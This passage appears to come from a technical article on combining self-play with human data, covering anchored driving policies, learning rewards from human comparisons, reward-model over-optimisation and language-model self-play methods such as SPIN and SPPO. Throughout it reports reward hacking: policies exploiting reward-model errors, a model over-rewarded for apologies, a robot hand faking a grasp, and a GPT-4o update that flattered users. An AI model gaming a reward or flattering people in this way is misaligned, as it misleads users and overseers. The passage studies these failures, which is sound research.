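The 30 minutes covers only the driving that the anchor imitated. The road maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from up to 50,000 other recordings, or 125 hours. Training did not use the drivers' movements between start and finish, but the starting positions and destinations still contain a good deal of information about human driving. For example, if a car starts in the right-hand lane and its destination is further along that lane, those two points strongly suggest where it should drive.

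The variety of practice scenes mattered even more than the anchor. With the same 30 minutes of human driving, the at-fault rate was 14% when the cars practised in ten scenes and 0.7% with 50,000.

Designers may be able to generate starting positions and destinations instead of recording them. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues fitted an anchor to driving in Boston, then ran self-play on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. A simple program used the map, speed limits and traffic density to place the cars and choose their goals. Training used no recordings of Singapore drivers, but the map had to show which way traffic runs in each lane. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to over 90%, and realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians in generated scenes without an anchor, but its designers supply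 separate rewards for each type of road user.

The "people" in the main test were also recordings, which follow the same path whatever the tested car does. A real driver might brake for a car that pushes in, or wave on one that hesitates. A car can even achieve a low collision rate in this test by learning to deal with recordings rather than people. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly against recorded traffic, the at-fault collision rate in that traffic fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than for any self-play policy, but it was 0.8–1.2% when these cars drove among copies of themselves.

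The researchers also tried 200 difficult scenes in which the other cars could react, controlled by a simple rule-based model that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The anchor helped less here than it did with recordings.

| Human driving used in the anchor | At-fault, recorded traffic | At-fault, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
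| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Rule-based cars also differ from human drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that such cars are predictable and cooperative. The researchers tested an unanchored self-play policy with several kinds of traffic in scenes chosen for difficult interactions. The policy scored 59 out of 100 among cars trained in the same way, 47 among reactive cars that imitated people and 37 among cars that replayed recordings. These results support the case for human data, but only a trial with human drivers could show how well the anchored cars interact with them.

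### A manner of pursuing a given goal

In the choice rule, Q comes from the reward and τ comes from human data. When the two conflict strongly, the reward usually determines the choice, which can help when the human data is flawed. The recordings Cornelisse and Vinitsky used were imperfect, and replaying the drivers' actions in the simulator sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time. In the scenes where they trained, the anchored cars went off the road in only about 4% of runs, because the reward penalised it.

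When the reward doesn't favor one behavior over another, the anchor passes on whatever people did, good or bad. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 cases in which their cars, trained without an anchor, ran a stop sign. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle the car needed to deal with, so the reward did not favor stopping. An anchor fitted to drivers who always stop might restore the habit, but if those drivers rolled through stop signs, the cars would learn to do the same.

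*TerraZero* (2026) objects that this kind of penalty keeps behaviour close to the recorded driving, even though self-play might find something better. A smaller λ lets behaviour move further from the recordings, but the designers have to decide how much human-likeness to give up for a higher reward, because the recordings don't determine that trade-off.

The recordings also cannot correct the goal. If the designers gave an anchored car the wrong destination, it would probably still drive there, keeping its distance and giving way at junctions. Half an hour of steering and braking contains little evidence about why the drivers were making their journeys, or whether they wanted to make them. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy learned to drive more like a human, but its training already included the destination and the value of arriving safely. Diplodocus likewise learned how people play Diplomacy,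 under a scoring system that someone else had chosen.

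## Learning a reward from human comparisons and practising against it

With an anchor fitted to human driving, the designers still choose the goal. People can also supply the goal by comparing examples of a system's behaviour. A reward model trained on these comparisons then scores the practice that nobody watches. This is the most direct way to combine a lot of self-generated experience with a little supervision.

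Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method could work with deep neural networks. They wanted to train agents in behaviour that a person can recognise but not easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

### Comparing two short clips

The training has five steps:

1. The agent acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more reward from the current reward model.
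2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
4. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.
5. The agent practises against the updated reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

These steps run at the same time, so the agent does not wait for the person.

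The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's reward r is the sum. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the rewards of two clips into a prediction:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that the person will pick A half the time. This rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher and 95% if it is three points higher. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

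The training penalty is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the model gave A 73% and the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's reward and lowers A's. The formula places every clip on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

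To decide which clips to show, they trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons. The program generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

### What the comparisons taught

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
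|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Matched or beat training on the true score in some games, fell short in others |
| Backflip | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

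People typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so most tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, the labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than the same algorithm trained on points. An agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom earns points, but people tended to favour any progress towards passing. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

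Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. A program had generated the labels from the true score, so human labelling errors did not cause this. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from early play, and as it practised, the agent reached situations that the labels did not cover.

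### Learning from fewer labels

At the start of training, an agent moves at random, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore had agents practise alone first, with a reward for reaching situations unlike those they had already met. This gave people more varied clips to compare. *PEBBLE* also rescored all of the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changed, so that old practice remained useful.

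With 1,400 comparisons, these agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward benchmark, even when Lee and colleagues gave it up to 2,100 comparisons. A program made the comparisons in these tests. When the researchers made them themselves, they taught an agent to backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in the 2017 paper, but neither paper scores its backflips.

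They also trained a two-legged robot on a standard hand-written reward, and it earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. A robot trained on 200 human comparisons walked on both legs.

For language models, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that fewer than 20,000 labels collected during training matched the results of 200,000 collected in advance. Their reward model estimates its own uncertainty, which helps the program choose informative questions. They expect a million labels to match the results of a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

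The number of labels a system needs also depends on which things it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that steals candy and gets a penalty. Its owner would want it to avoid other harmful acts without trying each one. It can do this only if it groups those acts roughly as people do.

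Wynn and colleagues tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the morality of each action and the similarity of each pair. The researchers built simple learning agents, each using similarity judgements from a different language model. Each agent practised on 25 actions for 1,000 steps, with the human ratings as its reward, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

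Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's earned higher ratings in both stages and chose fewer bad actions while learning. The pattern was much the same for ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the rating of how difficult each action is, for which human-like similarity judgements made no significant difference on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person.

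The result is encouraging, but the ratings were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the agents learned one group's shared opinion. A thousand rounds of feedback is also far more than most people would give a household robot.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still provide a poor reward to practise against. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4. The reward model correctly ranks the first answer above the second, but it gives the third the highest score because of an irrelevant feature.

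Suppose the three scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table applies the choice rule for anchored policies to these scores, with the starting policy as the anchor. A smaller λ means heavier training.

| Training | Share of third answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training improves the answers because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Heavier training favours the third, and the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called *over-optimisation*. Before training, someone who checked a hundred answers would have seen the third about twice, and could easily have concluded that the reward model was sound.

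Practice against a reward model favours any behaviour that the model overrates, a problem that Go avoids because its rules score every game correctly. The policy is much like the adversary that beat KataGo, since it trains against a fixed network and repeats whatever works. But KataGo's defeat could be confirmed from the rules of Go, while no one can tell from a reward model's high score alone whether the policy has succeeded or exploited an error.

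*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can raise its score from such a model by apologising more, whether or not an apology is warranted.

### How far a policy can move before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's scores.

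Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and the starting policy scores zero. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up.

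The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, so quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, R peaks at about 1.8 near d = 4.5 and returns to zero near d = 12.2. If β were 0.3 instead, the peak would be near d = 10.3, so a moderately better reward model can allow much more practice before quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β.

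They also tested a simpler method, best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The curve for this method was R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement did not follow a simple formula. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, whereas making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one.

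For quality to decline, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone would only make quality rise more slowly than the score. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of any gain in score would then be real, on average, so quality would still rise.

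Where the errors occur therefore matters as much as their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, so practising against it does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers matters most.

### Measurements on newer models

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work still finds the effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

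Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers.

This peak grew very slowly, in line with the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional, 500 times as many labels would increase it by only 40%. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

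Their theory also suggests that a policy's KL divergence from its starting point should grow roughly with the log of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels would justify an increase of about 2.3 nats. The theory assumes that pairs are chosen without using earlier answers. Asghari and colleagues do use earlier answers to choose pairs, which may help explain why their method learns more from each label.

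Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that act as reward models for short stories. Their gold model, with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes. Smaller models learned to predict its judgments, some by answering immediately and others by reasoning in writing first. The models that reasoned were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained against the models that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings from the gold model.

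One policy trained against a reasoning reward model rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. Its counterpart, trained against a reward model that answered immediately, peaked at 961. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the two kinds of reward model also differed in their training, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the results from Raychev and colleagues are a reason not to choose a reward model solely by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples.

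Faulty rewards have also affected released products. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees testing it noticed the same habit.

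### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

In the driving experiments, a KL penalty taught the cars how people drive. Here, it mainly limits how far practice can move the policy from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Designers also have to decide where to stop. Outside an experiment, they have no gold score to show them the peak, so they need new human judgements to find it.

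Another remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. A behaviour that one model overrates may get a low score from another. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If apologetic answers won many comparisons, every model trained on those comparisons may overrate apologies. Jacob Eisenstein and others write in the title of a 2023 study, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

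New human labels address the problem more directly. Once a policy starts apologising in every answer, people can compare those answers with plainer ones, and the next reward model can learn from their choices. If the reward model labelled the comparisons itself, it would repeat its mistake.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the effect of collecting fresh labels in k rounds, each covering an equal part of the distance. The final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. In the illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would give a score of about 6.8 at d = 12.2, where a single round gives zero. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, meaning each new reward model is as useful as the first.

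In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds and found smaller benefits. They used small language models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and the best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every design.

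Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable, but it lost what the policy had learned in earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from different rounds and using the lowest of their scores, but neither eliminated over-optimisation.

People also have to judge more answers in each round. If a policy keeps finding new errors, they have to keep judging for as long as it practises.

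### User approval as a reward

These remedies bring a reward model closer to the labels, but the labels may not reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave this problem out, because they defined the gold model's output as correct. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows how this can happen in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

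The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

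In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards them. The company did not publish measurements of each change's effect, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

OpenAI's checks before releasing the update included no specific test for sycophancy, and its other automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company decided to release it based on their response.

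The thumbs-up signal may have measured approval quite accurately, unlike the reward model in the example of the three answers, which misjudged what people would prefer. But a click records only the first reaction, and people can like an answer when they read it and still be worse off for following it. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

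*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar signal, the "Love" reactions that users give to a chatbot's answers. Across ten past updates, a reward model's predictions of the rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper still recommends using the model only alongside other checks, such as those for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

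More clicks would have helped OpenAI better estimate what users approved of, but not whether the advice was good for them. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and says it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when users in trials like the model.

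## Language models that compete with their own answers

When a Go program plays against itself, it plays both sides and the rules determine the winner. Researchers have set up similar contests for language models, also called self-play, in which a model's answers compete with each other or with those of an earlier version. Most questions have no equivalent of the rules of Go, so judging which answer is better relies on information from people. This can be a collection of good answers or a *preference model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

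### Telling a model's answers from the examples

Developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example answers before they use comparisons. After a while, more imitation of the same examples stops helping. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe a method called SPIN that gets more out of them. Each round has three steps:

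1. The current model writes its own answer to each prompt in the collection.
2. A copy of the model trains on pairs of answers, one from the examples and one from the model. Training makes the example more likely relative to the model's answer.
3. The copy becomes the current model and writes the answers for the next round.

For an example answer y and a model's answer y′, training reduces the penalty

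log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = λ ln(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − λ ln(p_new(y′)/p_old(y′))

The copy starts identical to the old model, so m is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If λ is 1, and training doubles the probability of the example and halves that of the model's answer, m rises to 1.39 and the penalty falls to 0.22.

Improvement stops when the model's answers match the examples. Each kind of answer then appears equally often on both sides of the pairs, so any change that lowers the penalty on some pairs raises it at least as much on others. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove this, and also show that a perfectly trained copy would give each answer a probability proportional to

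p_old × (p_examples/p_old)^(1/λ)

Suppose 80% of the examples cite a source, but only 20% of the model's answers do. With λ = 2, the model's share would rise to 50% after one round, 67% after two and 74% after three. It would keep approaching 80% but never pass it, even if people wanted a source in every answer.

In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for four rounds on 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point combined. Training the model further to imitate the same dataset instead added less than a point.

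One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The example answer explains that current data is unavailable and suggests buses. The model's first answer gave exact, probably made-up percentages for cars, public transport, cycling and walking. After one round, it described the options without percentages.

OpenAI's models generated the dialogues in this dataset, although Chen, Deng and colleagues call the example answers human. The human information in them therefore comes indirectly, from what people had taught those models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples limits how well the method can perform.

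### Preferences that go in a circle

A preference model can compare new answers, so its users don't need an example of a good answer to every prompt. It can also represent circular preferences, which the Bradley–Terry scores of most reward models cannot. Suppose people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores would be equal, so they would predict 50% for every pair.

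Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that individuals sometimes have inconsistent preferences like these. Groups can have them even when each member is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

In the 70% example, a model that always gives A loses 70% of its contests with C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its contests with A, because it wins 50% of the time when it also gives A, 30% when it gives B and 70% when it gives C. The same is true against B and C, and so against any mixture of the three.

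This mix is the *equilibrium policy* of the contest, also called the von Neumann winner. It is the policy π* with the best worst-case result:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′. One side's win rate is always 100% minus the other's, so the contest works like a two-player zero-sum game, and the guarantee from those games applies. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its contests against any other policy. But this is a guarantee about the judge's preferences, and it covers people's preferences only as far as the judge predicts them.

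An equilibrium can also leave people dissatisfied. With the three groups above, the equal mix gives each person their favourite answer only a third of the time. A model with data on which group each user belonged to could always give them their favourite, but overall win rates don't include that data.

### Self-Play Preference Optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, describe a way to approach this equilibrium, known as SPPO. Each round updates the probability of every answer y according to

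π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_old))

where P(y ≻ π_old) is how often y beats an answer from the current model, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against its own answers, A wins 50% of the time, B 42% and C 58%. With η = 5, the next version gives A 58% of the time, B 13% and C 29%.

A language model can produce far too many answers to update one by one, so Wu and colleagues approximate the rule. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and a preference model called PairRM estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

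(ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_old) − ½))²

so an answer that wins half its contests keeps its probability. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters and learned from human comparisons. The prompts, about 60,000 of them, came from a public dataset called UltraFeedback, and each of the three rounds used a different third.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates include a correction for GPT-4's tendency to favour longer answers. DPO, a common method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, used the same judge here.

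| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |

SPPO used the judge better than DPO did, though a DPO model that the company Snorkel trained with PairRM reached 26.4%. The comparison also doesn't show that circular preferences explain SPPO's advantage. SPPO trains on each answer's win rate, while DPO only widens the gap between two answers, and training on win rates could help even if PairRM's preferences were never circular.

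On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the Mistral model's average score rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two rounds of SPPO, then slipped to 66.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that training a model towards PairRM's preferences may not always improve its general performance and can even harm it.

### Settling on one model

Updates like SPPO's may never settle. If the example with A, B and C continued with the same step size, C would make up 74% of answers after five rounds, and B would overtake it after seven. B's rise would then favour A, and the cycle would continue. With small enough steps, the average of all the versions approaches the equal mix, but the latest version may not. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that using the average would require storing and running many models.

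A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can stop the circling, but it also pulls the final model towards the reference and away from the equilibrium. Magnetic Preference Optimization therefore periodically replaces the reference, which Wang, Ma and colleagues call a magnet, with a copy of the current model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each magnet brings the model closer to the equilibrium, so developers can use the final model by itself.

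In the Diplomacy and driving experiments, the anchor had to stay fixed because it contained information about how people behave. Here the judge contains that information, and the magnet only stabilizes training.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the method on safety with a 2-billion-parameter model and a preference model trained on public comparison datasets. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's 51.8% of the time after one round, 69.9% after two and 79.5% after three. A version trained without self-play on the same number of prompts won 30.1% of comparisons and tied 54.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, because a model that always faces the same opponent can learn to beat it without getting better in general.

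The model improved over three rounds, but that is too few to show that it had reached an equilibrium. In a separate test of general ability, four rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score only from 33.2 to 34.0.

### When the judge is too confident

SPPO treats the judge's win rates as accurate targets. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (June 2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often predicts a near-certain win for one of two answers that mean almost the same thing. Training then pushes the model hard towards differences that may not matter to anyone.

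S-SPPO moves such win rates towards 50%. A separate network measures how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and training replaces the judge's win rate P with

½ + (1 − similarity) × (P − ½)

If PairRM gives an answer a 95% chance of winning, the target becomes 54.5% when the similarity is 0.9 and 86% when it is 0.2. The method also penalises the model for representing the two answers too similarly inside its network, because doing so could make its output less varied.

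The table compares the two methods on Llama 3 8B, with the same judge and prompts. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user queries, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Benchmark | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | SPPO | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | S-SPPO | 31.3% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Arena-Hard | SPPO | 31.0% | 30.1% | 29.8% |
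| Arena-Hard | S-SPPO | 30.0% | 30.6% | 31.5% |
| MT-Bench | SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| MT-Bench | S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |

SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell by 1.2 points, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe as a severe collapse. On 500 queries, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. The results are more convincing taken together, because S-SPPO finished ahead on all three benchmarks.

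The correction assumes that people hardly care about the difference between similar answers. This is often true, but two sets of medical instructions might differ only in the dose. If the network rated them as nearly identical, S-SPPO would weaken the judge's preference for the safe one.

### Models that write their own prompts

All of these methods need a supply of prompts. *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes eva, a system in which a creator writes new prompts and a solver answers them. The solver gives several answers to each existing prompt, and a reward model scores them. The creator then writes variations on the prompts whose best and worst scores are far apart, for example by adding constraints.

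The gap between the answers' scores is a rough measure of how much the solver could learn. It is small when a prompt is so easy that all the answers score well, or so hard that they all score badly. Absolute Zero used success rates to choose programming exercises for a similar reason, but Python could confirm each success. With a reward model, a large gap might also mean that the model has misjudged one of the answers, in which case eva would produce more prompts that lead to the same mistake.

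Ye, Agarwal and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, a reward model called ArmoRM, and 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, mostly written by people. After one round of DPO, the model won 51.6% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. A second round raised this to 60.1% with eva's prompts and to 59.8% with new UltraFeedback prompts. When the creator picked at random which prompts to vary, the model won 57.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from the new variations, and some came from choosing the right prompts.

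The benefit was smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, where eva raised the length-corrected win rate from 55.0% to 55.4%. Ye and colleagues also found that eva helped more when the reward model was better.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes a method that needs no starting prompts. One model acts as both the Challenger, which writes prompts, and the Solver, which answers them. A special instruction tells the model when to act as the Challenger. The Solver gets reward for answers that a reward model scores highly, while the Challenger gets more reward when the Solver's average score is low. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the Challenger from writing meaningless text.

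The Challenger's prompts became harder during training. After 500 steps, it generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank. A later prompt was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The last two are difficult, but few people would ask for them.

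In some runs, training degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most prompts in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. The researchers then had the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point checklist, which included whether the user would probably like the answer's style. They added this rating to the rewards for both roles, which also rewarded the Challenger for writing clear, answerable prompts. Training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

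Tests of the method used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. An untrained copy of the original would win a third of these comparisons, tie a third and lose a third.

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts | 40.9% |
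| Self-play without the checklist | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the checklist | 40.6% |
| Existing prompts, then self-play without the checklist | 40.0% |
| Existing prompts, then self-play with the checklist | 43.1% |

Self-play nearly matched training on existing prompts, and adding it after that training improved the result. The final model did much better on open-ended conversation but worse on Koala, a set of queries typical of chatbot users. The researchers think this is because the Challenger tends to write orderly, structured prompts. Real prompts contain information about what people ask for, which the Challenger must infer from its pretraining.

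### Self-play on tasks without a verifier

The problems with prompts and judges are still open. In their position paper *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed self-play studies and found them clustered in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Creative writing, open-ended dialogue and scientific hypotheses have received much less attention.

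Yu, Mou and colleagues also measured the variety of prompts that models write, using a score that estimates how many distinct kinds a set contains. With no examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 wrote 1,000 prompts that scored 12.0, and GPT-5.5 wrote 1,000 that scored 11.1. A reference set of only 175 instructions scored 20.0. When the researchers used that whole set to guide the writing of new prompts, the score rose to 29.1, so a little outside data can add a lot of variety.

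One test of judges used 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone might make the worse answer look better. Each judge made the comparisons with and without a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer).

| Judge | Correct without rubric | Correct with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 75% |
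| RM-R1, a reward model | 47% | 65% |
| Nemotron-BRRM, a reward model | 43% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The cases were difficult, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary answers. But a model that practises against a judge tends to find the cases the judge gets wrong, and these judges gave little protection against this without a rubric. Even with one, they chose the worse answer at least 16% of the time.

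Yu and colleagues warn that more rounds of training may not help much. In one experiment with self-labelled mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds. After that, its score either rose very little or fell slightly.

### Where the knowledge of people comes from

Each of these methods starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned a good deal from human writing. The table lists what else each one uses.

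| Method | What decides the contest | Source of human information |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Whether an answer came from the examples | Example answers, second-hand in the experiment, and their prompts |
| SPPO and S-SPPO | PairRM | Human comparisons used to train PairRM, and about 60,000 prompts |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | A preference model | Public comparison datasets, and prompts |
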